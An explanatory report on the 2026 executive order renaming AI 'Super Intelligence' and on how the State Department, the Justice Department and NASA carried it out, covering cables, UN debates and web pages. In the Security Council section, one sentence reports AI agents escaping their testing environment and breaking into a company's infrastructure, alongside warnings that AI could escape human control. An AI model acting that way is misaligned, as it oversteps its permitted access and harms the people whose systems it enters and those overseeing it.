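# The State Department's "Super Intelligence" Cable and How US Agencies Carried Out Executive Order 14434

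## What Executive Order 14434 requires

The US State Department told its staff in an internal cable to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to change legal language or historical records. The news sites Nextgov and Defense One reported the cable on 20 October 2026.

The department was carrying out Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch agencies, such as the State Department, the Pentagon and NASA. It can tell officials how to do their work, but it cannot change a law that Congress has passed. The order, titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at 91 FR 63129. It makes "Super Intelligence", or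 "SI", the executive branch's name for the technology generally known as artificial intelligence, or AI.

### The speech at the United Nations

Trump announced the change to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, a week before he signed the order. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He said all US documents "and hopefully the world's" would from then on use the word "super", which he called much more accurate.

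In the speech that introduced the new name, Trump also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, compared warnings about its dangers to a hoax, and promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". Walker noted that Trump had begun pushing for a new name only days earlier, amid protests over data centers and worry about jobs. Part of the purpose therefore seems to have been to make an unpopular technology sound better, though that doesn't make the name wrong.

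Trump had tried out alternatives on Truth Social, his social network, including "superior intelligence" and, according to Schwartz (2026) in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, "supreme". He polled his followers several times, and accounts of the results differ. Kitson (2026), in *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, reported that "super" received 65% of more than 50,000 responses, while Walker reported that "superior" won at least one poll. Both may be right, since they may be describing different polls.

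### What agencies have to write

Trump signed the order at a White House lunch with leaders of the AI industry, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a WIRED article. The order binds executive departments and agencies, but not Congress, the courts, the states or private firms, including those whose leaders attended the lunch.

The order's main clause requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they would otherwise have used "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), says the requirement covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials (writing that is not itself law). The last category makes the requirement very broad. For example, the requirement applies to a letter to a senator, a press release, a strategy paper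 or a web page about software that reads X-rays.

Agencies must make the switch to the "maximum extent permitted by law", a kind of phrase that appears in many presidential orders. They must therefore make the change wherever they legally can, but not where a statute fixes the wording. For example, the chapter of federal law that contains the order's definition also sets up a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, and an agency has no power to change that name because Congress chose it.

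The order may also contain a stricter clause. According to *Trump Renames AI to Super Intelligence* (Sam, 2026), an explainer on the benefits site GovtSchemes, the order requires agencies to no longer "acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Read literally, this would stop an agency from writing "Super Intelligence (formerly AI)" on its website, because the parenthesis acknowledges the old term. It would also make it harder for an official to answer a letter from a member of the public who asks about "AI". However, GovtSchemes is a weaker source than a law firm, and Wiley's lawyers described the duty simply as using one term in place of the other, so this one verb is weak evidence of a stricter duty.

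The order sets no deadline for agencies to make the switch. Wiley's lawyers described the duty as prospective, meaning it applies to what agencies write from now on. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) lists a deadline among the main points, but that deadline gave the president's science adviser 60 days to submit a draft legal definition of SI. In practice, each agency could choose its own pace. Within days of the signing, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government's voluntary AI standards, had posted a notice that it was working to update its communications. The Energy Department issued guidance on 14 October, about two weeks after the signing. The State Department had emailed its diplomats about the wording as early as September.

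Agencies need not rewrite documents that predate the order. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) lists the exempt records as rules, presidential measures, contracts, grants and other historical material. Wiley's lawyers read the order as still allowing the president, an agency or Congress to change such documents through later action.

Websites are hard to classify because they are on the list of covered materials but are also where agencies keep their old documents. A page that an agency published in 2024, and that the public still reads every day, could count as either a website or a historical record. The Energy Department told its staff that they need not update content they had already published, but another agency could read the same clauses and decide to update its old pages.

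Trump has since talked as if the rule were broader. On 27 October he posted that the government would remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents "and everything else", and he urged *The Wall Street Journal* to adopt his term. EconoTimes pointed out that he gave no date or method of enforcement. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that he has also called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". Such statements may well affect how eagerly officials comply, but they do not amend the order, which still covers only the executive branch's own non-statutory writing.

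### Why a spam filter is now Super Intelligence

The order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies and systems that already count as "artificial intelligence" under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024), so a system doesn't have to pass any threshold of ability to qualify. That definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and covers any "machine-based system" that can, for objectives that humans have defined, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options.

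Congress meant this to be broad, and it is. Take a spam filter:

- People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox.
- It reads each incoming message. This is its perception of a (virtual) environment.
- It has a model of which words turn up in which kind of mail, which it learned from messages that users had marked as junk or genuine. Suppose "winner" appears in 20% of junk messages and 1% of genuine ones, and that half of all mail is junk. Then a message containing "winner" is junk with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%.
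- It combines evidence of this sort across the whole message. If the total passes some threshold, it moves the message to the junk folder.

The email filter makes a prediction and then a decision that changes what is in somebody's inbox. It therefore meets the statutory definition of AI, which makes it Super Intelligence under the order. Engineers have been building filters like this since the late 1990s. They only sort mail, and they make mistakes doing it, so nobody would call one superintelligent.

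The order doesn't require an agency to call every such tool "Super Intelligence". An IT office can still call its spam filter a "spam filter". But if the office used to list the filter as an AI system, its next list will include it as an SI system.

The table shows how the terms divide up three kinds of system.

| System | "AI" in the statute | "SI" in the order | "Superintelligence" in the older sense |
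| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leading chatbot of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not on the usual definition |
| Hypothetical machine that outthinks the best humans in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns are identical because the order uses the full statutory definition. Dickey, a lawyer who works on privacy and AI, therefore called the immediate change linguistic. An agency that regulated or bought a system as AI on 28 September had the same powers over it on 30 September.

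### What "superintelligence" meant before

The third column creates a problem because "superintelligence" was already a technical term. Croxton (2026) wrote in the first line of *'Super Intelligence'*, a Defense One explainer published the day after the UN speech, that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, gave *Newsweek* the usual definition of a superintelligence for the report that Kitson carried: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term. A system only slightly better than a good professional does not qualify, nor does a chess program, which excels in just one field. Giella found that AI companies define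 the word somewhat differently, but that it typically refers to something hypothetical.

People mostly use the word "superintelligence" when arguing about danger. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Meanwhile, the White House has been running a competition for children to explore "super intelligence". Sanders and the White House mean quite different things by the term, but a reader who doesn't know the history can't easily tell.

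Spelling helps a little to distinguish the technical term, normally written "superintelligence", from the order's "Super Intelligence". But the difference is lost in speech, and writers mix up the two forms. The headline of Giella's article on the confusion uses the one-word spelling for Trump's rebrand, as does the summary above Dickey's analysis, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

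Walker asked the White House on the day of the UN speech whether Trump meant to invoke the older idea, and got no immediate answer. The order's definition suggests that he did not, since it contains no claim that any machine has overtaken people. The order's statement of purpose is less clear.

### Has the technology outgrown its old name?

In that passage Trump gave a different reason from the one he gave the UN, which was that the term "Artificial Intelligence" sounds fake. He argued that American innovators have built technologies that "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term came into use. In his account, today's frontier systems (the most capable ones) do more than imitate or automate separate pieces of human intelligence. They also amplify human ingenuity and let people do what was previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. As these systems improve,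 he argued, they come to represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

The argument about capabilities is better than the one about fakery, because it at least concerns the technology rather than the connotations of an adjective, and frontier systems have improved enormously. "Artificial" can mean sham, as in an artificial smile, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. John McCarthy, who proposed the name "artificial intelligence" for a meeting of scientists at Dartmouth College in the 1950s, plainly had the second sense in mind.

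Its history is doubtful, though. McCarthy and his colleagues based their proposal for the Dartmouth meeting on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Today's systems are far beyond anything the Dartmouth group could build, but it is much harder to show that they are beyond what the group envisioned.

A bigger problem is that the argument concerns frontier systems, while the definition covers everything that counted as AI before. Someone could accept the claims about science and medicine and still see no reason to rename spam filters. A narrower order that reserved "Super Intelligence" for systems above some level of ability would have fitted the argument much better. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants roughly that division. He predicted that Congress would not use "SI" except for a frontier language model that is "close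 to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence", as Giella quoted him.

Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that the old name was inaccurate too. A spam filter that counts words is not intelligent in any ordinary sense, yet people have accepted calling it artificial intelligence for decades. Names of fields are often loose labels, so perhaps "super intelligence" can be one as well.

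Unlike "artificial intelligence," the new label was already the name of something else. Researchers, companies and legislators currently use that term when discussing the same technology, often in the same conversation. This overlap was Dubé's main complaint. He thought the label premature while people still debate how soon AI will surpass human intelligence, and he expected "brand confusion" to keep it from catching on unless technology leaders adopted it. Dickey saw a practical problem for organizations that deal with the government. They will find "SI" in agency documents and "AI" in statutes, contracts and their own policies, and will have to work out each time whether the two terms refer to the same systems.

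The name has some support within the industry. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that it "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already underway. This is probably the most defensible reading, and it fits the order's statement that the term captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, since promise and potential are about what AI may become. Some experts have accordingly called the term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

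Trump still maintains that it is the more accurate term. He repeated this on 4 December, then added that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He seems to have meant the word in its older sense, which describes how capable a system is, rather than as defined in the order he signed in September.

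## The first State Department instruction, September 2026

The first known written instruction went to a single bureau a week before the order. On 22 September, shortly after Trump's UN speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, sent an email titled "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI" to the staff of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which runs the US missions to the UN and other multilateral bodies. The Associated Press (AP) obtained the email the next day, and ABC News carried the AP story as *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026).

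Drager asked staff to change all references to artificial intelligence "in our documents and positions" and said the bureau would use "SI" in "all remarks, positions and press elements" from then on. Remarks and press elements are speeches and material for journalists. Positions matter more because they set out what a delegation wants from a negotiation, what it can accept and what it will refuse. Other countries don't normally see position papers, but American diplomats speak from them, so their wording tends to be used in negotiations.

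Drager made no exceptions in the passages that AP quoted. The department-wide cable in October exempted legal language and historical records, but someone who followed his email literally would also have renamed treaties and edited old speeches. He probably didn't intend that, since he was writing in a hurry and "our documents" suggests he meant papers that the bureau itself produces.

The only basis he gave was "the president's remarks at the GA today" (the General Assembly), because Trump had not yet signed an executive order. This was not much of a legal problem, since a senior official hardly needs an order to tell a bureau how to write its own papers. But the speech only announced the name, and the definition came with the order a week later. Until then, American diplomats had no official text to cite if a foreign colleague asked what "SI" covered.

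AP's report was based on one email to one bureau. AP wrote that it was not immediately clear whether other State Department bureaus had done the same or would do so, and that it did not know of similar instructions at other agencies. Some later coverage overstated the instruction's scope. NTB's *Amerikanske diplomater har fått ordre om å si SI*, a Norwegian wire story, described a State Department order to its diplomats in general. The headline of Euronews' *'Artificial' is out* (2026), published five days before Trump signed any order, said that Trump himself had ordered "officials" to use the term.

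That bureau had an obvious reason to go first. It mainly handles UN affairs, the president had just announced the change at the UN, and the Security Council was due to discuss AI the next day.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened the meeting. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), four people would brief the council's 15 members before the governments spoke. Yoshua Bengio, vice-chair of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, would go first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

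The meeting was mainly about the dangers of AI. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that it took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Delangue described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into his company's infrastructure. AP reported in a second story, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), that Altman told the council "we could lose control of the future to AI".

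Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke for the United States. *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, a Turkish-language report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, is the best evidence that he used the new term. It quotes him directly as referring to "süper zeka", literally "super intelligence". Translated back into English, he said that the United States completely rejects any attempt to create a globalist system to control super intelligence.

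This is nearly the same as Trump's line about a "globalist scheme" from the day before. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes him as still calling the technology "the artificial intelligence being spoken of so much" in that sentence. Kratsios seems to have reused the line with the new term.

He had made the same point in February using the old term. At an AI summit in New Delhi he said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The American position was therefore the same seven months later, although its vocabulary had changed overnight.

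It is harder to say how consistently he used the term. AP reported that US representatives used "SI" at the meeting, but not how often. The remarks by Kratsios that AP quoted in English contain neither name. He said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", and that Washington wanted its allies to share in "the benefits of this technology". He may have said "this technology" to avoid saying "super intelligence" to foreign ministers, but the phrase is ordinary, so I would not read much into it.

 

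Trump also said "AI" in the speech announcing the new name, when he complained about people who say "that AI is going to kill us all".

Everyone else AP quoted on the subject still used the old name. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted global standards to make AI development safe, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that the international community "must now regulate AI". Borenstein noted that the leaders who spoke after Trump in the General Assembly also said "artificial intelligence". This is weak evidence that other governments had rejected the American term, because most of them had presumably written their speeches before they heard of it, and their foreign ministries had only a day to adopt it.

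The UN continued to use the term "artificial intelligence". Anadolu Ajansı gave the title of the meeting as "artificial intelligence and international security". The council's president had read out a similar agenda item at the start of the debate a year earlier, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The UN's official records of council meetings list each speech under the title of the agenda item, so an American statement about super intelligence is filed under a heading about artificial intelligence.

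The new term was especially awkward at this meeting because the briefers had come to warn about something close to superintelligence in the older sense. Kratsios then told the council that his government rejected attempts to control super intelligence. Delegates who had followed Trump's speech would have understood that Kratsios meant AI in general, but others could reasonably have concluded that the United States opposed controls on the machines that Altman and Amodei feared most.

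### Why joint texts are harder than speeches

A delegation can choose its own words in a speech, but it has to negotiate the wording of a resolution or treaty with other parties, who still say "artificial intelligence".

A UN resolution usually starts as a draft by one country or a small group. Other delegations propose changes, and the negotiators put square brackets around disputed wording, then work through the brackets until enough countries will support the text. To save time, they borrow heavily from earlier resolutions. Diplomats call these borrowed phrases "agreed language". A delegate can usually accept one without asking the capital for new instructions, because the government has accepted it before. A new phrase lacks that advantage, and a new name for the resolution's subject would appear in almost every paragraph.

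The United States helped make "artificial intelligence" agreed language. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Later that year the United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The UN's scientific panel also has "AI" in its name, so a diplomat who applied Drager's email mechanically would misname it as a Panel on Super Intelligence.

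The easy solution is for US diplomats to leave "artificial intelligence" in the joint text and say "super intelligence" in their own speech about it. This fits Drager's wording, since a UN resolution isn't one of "our documents". If the US wanted to go further, its delegation could accept the text and then state for the record that it understands "artificial intelligence" to mean what the US government calls Super Intelligence. UN delegations often make such statements after a vote, and they don't need anyone's agreement.

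Asking for the new term in the text itself would be much harder. Other delegations would want to know whether it means the same as "artificial intelligence". If it does, they have little reason to depart from the wording of their own laws and every earlier resolution. If it doesn't, they need a definition, and agreeing on one could take longer than negotiating the rest of the text. A draft written by the United States is a borderline case, because it starts as an American document and becomes a joint one once others begin to amend it.

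The United States can get the wording of UN texts changed when it cares enough. In April 2019 it threatened to veto a Security Council resolution on sexual violence in war, and Germany, which had drafted the text, removed a reference to sexual and reproductive health. But in that case the United States wanted words deleted because it objected to the policy behind them. With "super intelligence" it would be asking other countries to add a new name for something that already has one. A veto threat over that would look odd, and no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

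Translation adds another difficulty, since the UN issues its resolutions in six languages and the space in the English term "Super Intelligence" can disappear in the others. Euronews' edition in Spanish, one of the six, rendered Trump's term as the single word "superinteligencia". The German edition used "Superintelligenz", and NTB used "superintelligens". A negotiator who got "Super Intelligence" into the English version of a resolution might find that the Spanish version referred to superintelligence in the older sense. Anadolu Ajansı's headline called the technology "süper yapay zeka", or "super artificial intelligence", which restores "artificial", the word Trump wanted to remove.

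American policy limits how often this comes up, because a government that stays out of international AI frameworks has fewer joint texts to argue over. In June, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on such frameworks. But according to a senior State Department official in the same report, talks with allies continued about coordinated responses to certain national security threats, and such talks can produce joint statements.

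AP's story on the Drager email mentions no attempt by US negotiators to put "super intelligence" into a joint text, but AP published it only a day after the email, so it wouldn't cover any later attempt. A likely occasion for one is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would use the presidency to seek a single set of global standards for AI, and the United States is a G20 member.

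## The State Department cable, October 2026

The State Department's rule for its whole staff became public on 20 October, three weeks after Trump signed the order. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in Nextgov's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal cable extends the president's new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged. Defense One ran the same report fourteen minutes later as *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), so it doesn't corroborate the Nextgov version. Defense One's summary also leaves out the exceptions, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

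The text of the cable is not public, but its reported scope is much broader than that of the email Drager sent to his bureau in September.

Emails are the most ambitious item on the list. The department applied the order's term "official correspondence" to them, though it could be read more narrowly to mean signed letters. Even a short email about who is going to a meeting on AI presumably counts. Speeches and websites are more obvious targets because the public hears and reads them. Titles are harder to change because law or government-wide guidance sets some of them, and the department can't change those by itself.

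The exception for legal language seems at first to conflict with the Justice Department's directive. Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trent McCotter, the acting deputy attorney general, told employees in a memo of 6 October to use the new term in public communications, policy documents and other official records. McCotter said the directive "shall extend to court filings when appropriate".

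The two instructions are probably compatible, because a government lawyer can write "super intelligence" in her own argument and still quote a statute as Congress wrote it. "Legal language" would then mean the words of statutes, treaties and contracts, not everything a State Department lawyer writes. But this is an inference from another department's memo, and the State Department may have meant something broader.

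### How a cable works

A cable is a formal message that the State Department sends over its own messaging system, mostly between headquarters in Washington and the embassies, consulates and missions it calls posts. The name comes from the telegraph. By the time email arrived in the 1990s, the department had been sending cables electronically for twenty years, according to the National Archives' *Background Information on SMART and Recordkeeping*. Staff used them for almost everything, from requests for supplies to classified political reporting and dissent from department policy.

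The best-known cables go to Washington. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* describes them as "the formal written reports diplomats use to share insights from their posts". Cables from Washington more often contain instructions:

- In spring 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed one that directed embassies and consulates to run campaigns against foreign propaganda, and that endorsed Elon Musk's social network X as a tool for the job, according to Lawfare's *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (2026).
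- In April the department told diplomats around the world to raise concerns with their foreign counterparts about the copying of American AI models, as Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reported.
- A third example concerned only the department's own personnel. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) described how the department announced that StateChat, its in-house chatbot, would help pick the officers who sit on promotion panels.

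The "super intelligence" cable is more like the StateChat cable, because it is for managing the department's own staff and contains no requests to foreign governments. But it does affect what those governments hear.

The secretary of state has the authority to instruct the whole department, but he doesn't write most of the cables that do so. An office drafts the text, other offices with a stake in it agree to it (a step called clearance), and an authorized official approves it. Cables from headquarters then normally go out under the secretary's name, whoever wrote them, so his name on a cable doesn't show that he has read it. James Baker, secretary under George H. W. Bush, once said that 312,000 cables a year went out in his name, or more than 850 a day.

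Staff must follow a cable like this one because the president's order binds the department, and the secretary runs the department on the president's behalf. A cable can also take effect before the department updates its rulebooks. When the department changed its standard font in December 2025, it told staff to disregard the passages in its handbook that still named the old one.

A rule about wording depends in practice on someone checking it, and the State Department does check official public statements. *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, requires employees to get advance approval for official speeches, articles and interviews. The department's public affairs bureau reviews anything meant for an American audience. The ambassador or someone the ambassador chooses reviews what staff at a post say to local audiences.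 Reviewers normally have five working days for a speech and two for most social media posts.

The content has to be "in keeping with U.S. Government policy and positions", so a reviewer can send back a draft that uses "AI". Offices that publish constantly can get blanket permission to skip this review, but they have to set up internal checks, and the department can discipline staff who misuse the permission.

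The chapter excludes messages inside the government or between governments, so none of this applies to them. No one reviews an ordinary internal email, so compliance there depends on supervisors and habit. Speeches will probably switch quickly and emails will lag, even though the cable reportedly covers both.

The chapter also reaches some of what employees write in their own time. A diplomat who wants to publish a personal essay on American AI policy has to submit it first, but the review has limited purposes:

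- to catch classified or other protected information;
- to let the department prepare for any fallout;
- in rare cases, to identify something likely to harm the department's work.

The word "AI" in a private essay would hardly matter for any of them. The reported rule is about official communications in any case.

These review rules may help explain why on-the-record reactions from serving diplomats are hard to find. A diplomat who wanted to mock the new term on social media would probably have to show the post to the public affairs bureau first. She could object through the department's internal dissent channel without that review, but the public would not normally see her objection. The press office is also unlikely to comment. When reporters asked about an earlier leaked cable in 2024, it said the department doesn't comment on leaked internal documents. The absence of public complaints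 is therefore not much evidence of whether diplomats like the term.

### Three invented examples

For example, an American ambassador speaking at a foreign university about hospitals that use AI to read scans should say "super intelligence" throughout, because speeches are on the list and no law fixes the wording. Explaining the term once would help students who know the older meaning.

The obvious explanation ("which you probably know as AI") may break the order. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks how the order is working out, quotes the relevant sentence in full and confirms the stricter duty that GovtSchemes had described. The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of 'Artificial Intelligence' and 'AI' in any applicable setting". The ambassador might argue that a lecture hall full of foreign students isn't an "applicable setting", but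 that argument would depend heavily on two vague words.

The ambassador can at least answer a question about "AI" by talking about "super intelligence" without mentioning the difference. Trump did roughly this on *60 Minutes* in November, when his interviewer said "AI" throughout and he spoke of "SI, as I call it". She can probably also call the host country's AI strategy by its actual title. The Foreign Affairs Manual lets staff present views that differ from American policy if they make clear whose views they are, and repeating a title that a foreign government chose seems a much smaller departure from policy.

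As a second example, suppose an official emails a colleague to ask whether a translation tool belongs on the department's list of AI systems, and pastes in the definition from section 9401(3). She should keep "artificial intelligence" in the pasted text because it is legal language, but use the new term in the rest of the email, which is ordinary correspondence. She might write, "I think this SI tool meets the definition of 'artificial intelligence' in section 9401(3)."

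That sentence looks odd, but it is accurate because the order gives the two terms the same meaning. Altering the quotation would misstate the law, and a colleague who searched the U.S. Code for the altered wording wouldn't find the definition.

The exception is harder to apply to paraphrase. If the official writes that "the law requires us to list our AI systems", she is describing a legal duty without quoting the law. She should have written "SI" if the exception is read narrowly, but a broad reading allows "AI". The difference hardly matters between two colleagues, but in a letter about what a contractor has promised to deliver, quoting the contract is safer.

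The third example is a 2024 report on AI and human rights that is still on the department's website. The report is a historical record, so its title and text stay as they were. The new term applies to websites, though, so anyone who writes a new summary or menu heading for the report's page should use it. A link labeled "Super Intelligence and human rights" could therefore lead to a document that doesn't mention super intelligence.

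Staff could date the summary they wrote for the page in 2024 and leave it unchanged. But if the department publishes a second edition in 2027, that edition would be a new document and would have to say "super intelligence". The two editions would then differ on nearly every page even if their advice were identical.

### Earlier cables on fonts and gendered terms

The State Department has sent staff instructions of this sort before, and they leaked. The most useful comparison is *Return to Tradition*, the December 2025 cable that brought back the Times New Roman font. The technology blog Daring Fireball has posted the cable's full text.

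The cable's first paragraph labels it an "Action Request", which means that recipients have to act on it, and refers them to paragraph 4, which sets out the change. From 10 December, all papers sent through the Executive Secretariat to the department's most senior officials "must use" 14-point Times New Roman. Bureaus and overseas posts "also should adopt" it as their standard for other requested papers, and should check their templates and guidance.

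So the cable had a firm rule for papers going to top officials and a softer one for the rest, though its subject line described the font as "Required for All Department Paper". Anyone who read only the subject line would have thought the rule stricter than it was. Similarly, the word "orders" in headlines about the October cable doesn't show how firm each of its rules is.

The department said it chose the new font partly to make its style consistent, in line with a presidential directive called "One Voice for America's Foreign Relations". It also argued that serif typefaces, which have small strokes at the ends of the letters, look more formal and are standard in courts and legislatures. Its handbook only partly supports this. The passage the department quoted praises a "classic serif face" but also approves Helvetica, which has no serifs.

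The remaining reason was political. In 2023 the department had switched to Calibri, a font without serifs, after its diversity office recommended it as easier for people with disabilities to read. Rubio's department called the switch a wasteful diversity program and said it had achieved nothing. As evidence, it reported that staff handled 1,192 requests to make documents accessible in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 1,193 in 2022, and that the cost of this work rose by $145,000, or nearly 20%.

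These figures show little about the effects of Calibri. Making a document accessible often means adding labels so that software can read it aloud, and changing the font doesn't help with that. Calibri could have helped people with weak eyesight without reducing the number of cases. The department also gave no reason to think the font caused the higher costs.

No president had ordered the State Department to use Times New Roman, so it justified that change with a general directive, a handbook and some statistics. It did not need to build its own case for "super intelligence", because by October 2026 it had a presidential order that specifically addressed the term.

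Both cables exempt some formal legal documents, but the 2026 exceptions are harder to apply. In 2025 the department exempted papers that its treaty office and its presidential appointments office prepare for the president to sign, which still use the typewriter-style font Courier New. An employee knows whether she works in the treaty office, but she may not know whether a sentence in her email counts as legal language or whether an old web page counts as a historical record. The font rule is also much easier to check, because nobody has to understand a document to see which font it uses.

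Democratic administrations have used cables in this way too. The Calibri decision of 2023 went out by cable under Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state. On 5 February 2024, Blinken sent a cable on gender and language. National Review obtained the text, confirmed that it was genuine, and reported its contents in *Blinken Cautioned State Dept. Staff against ‘Misgendering’*.

Blinken's cable, titled "Modeling DEIA: Gender Identity Best Practices", advised staff to use gender-neutral language "whenever possible", such as "labor force" instead of "manpower" and "parent" instead of "mother" or "father". It also suggested putting their pronouns in their email signatures. The passages quoted in National Review read mostly as advice, and one describes the choice of pronouns as "a personal decision that should be respected". National Review is a conservative magazine and its article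 is openly hostile, so the verbs it uses to describe the instructions are not a good guide to how strict they were.

The reported rule on "super intelligence" seems firmer than Blinken's advice on vocabulary, and it rests more directly on a presidential order. But in both cases, the department's leaders sent a cable telling thousands of employees which words to prefer, partly for political reasons, and their opponents found it ridiculous.

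Such instructions can also be short-lived. Times New Roman was the department's standard font for nearly twenty years after 2004, through several changes of president, but its replacement, Calibri, lasted less than three years because it had become associated with one political side. The term "super intelligence" is unusually closely associated with one president, and a successor who disliked it could revoke the order and have the department send another cable.

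### The Pax Silica page

By early December, the department had only partly applied the rule to its web page for Pax Silica, its initiative to strengthen the international supply chain for AI. Giella found that the page called Pax Silica "the Department of State's flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used the term "AI" four times further down.

Someone at the department must have written or edited the first phrase after Trump's UN speech on 22 September, since the government had not adopted the term before then. An automatic search and replace would presumably have caught the other four mentions. Most likely, someone changed the prominent sentence at the top by hand and either didn't get to the others or didn't notice them.

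More charitably, some of the four mentions may belong to the names of agreements or to text that partner governments have approved, since Pax Silica involves other countries. The department would be right to leave those unchanged. Giella gave the number of mentions but not the sentences they appear in, so this explanation remains possible.

The order sets no deadline, so even if all four were oversights, the page wouldn't show that anybody had defied it. Inside the Suits treats such pages as evidence of how fast an agency is moving, not of whether it is complying. But the reported cable does list websites, and the department can't easily defend the page as a historical record because it has already rewritten the opening.

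The mixture of names could also mislead readers into thinking that the government is gathering chips and minerals in order to build a superintelligence.

One page is a very small sample, and Giella found it while looking for inconsistencies. She judged overall that officials had mostly complied. But this was the page for a project the department calls its flagship, about six weeks after the cable became public, so staff were probably no more thorough with the pages for obscure projects.

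## NASA's changes to communications and digital systems

Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, used internal documents and meeting recordings to describe how Executive Order 14434 was reshaping NASA's communications and digital systems. Space.com published the investigation on 16 October, 17 days after Trump signed the order. Top officials were pushing to speed up the work, and some employees had concerns about it.

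The administrator in the headline is Jared Isaacman, who runs NASA. The quotation is good evidence that people doing the work felt pressured, but it is someone else's description of the pressure, not an instruction in Isaacman's own words, and managers sometimes invoke the boss to get dull work done. Still, Dinner also had documents and recordings, which are better evidence of what officials wanted than employees' memories would be.

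The order has no deadline that would explain the hurry. An agency head has an obvious reason to move fast on something the president cares about this much. Making all the edits at once is also practical, since a half-finished change leaves two names in use.

On 21 September, the day before Trump's UN speech, the independent site NASA Watch posted a note to staff from Matt Anderson, NASA's deputy administrator. The site's editor, Keith Cowing, a former NASA biologist, titled the post *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI* (Cowing, 2026). Two days later, in *Super Intelligence Has Arrived!* (Cowing, 2026), he asked when NASA would have to start changing its websites.

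### The explainer page, before and after

The clearest public result is a page for general readers, *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). NASA edited an existing page and kept its original publication date of 13 May 2024, which is more than two years before the government adopted the term. NASA last updated the page on 6 November 2026.

In December 2025, NASA's main page on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence*, linked to this page under the title "What is Artificial Intelligence?" NASA has since changed this page's title and address and added a notice at the top that cites the order.

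NASA also changed which legal definition of artificial intelligence it uses. Trinity University's *Artifical* [sic] *Intelligence*, a guide for students, recorded in late 2025 that NASA took its definition from section 238(g) of the 2019 defense authorization act. NASA's page now uses section 9401(3), the same definition as the order. NASA could have switched at any time in between, but the order is the most likely reason.

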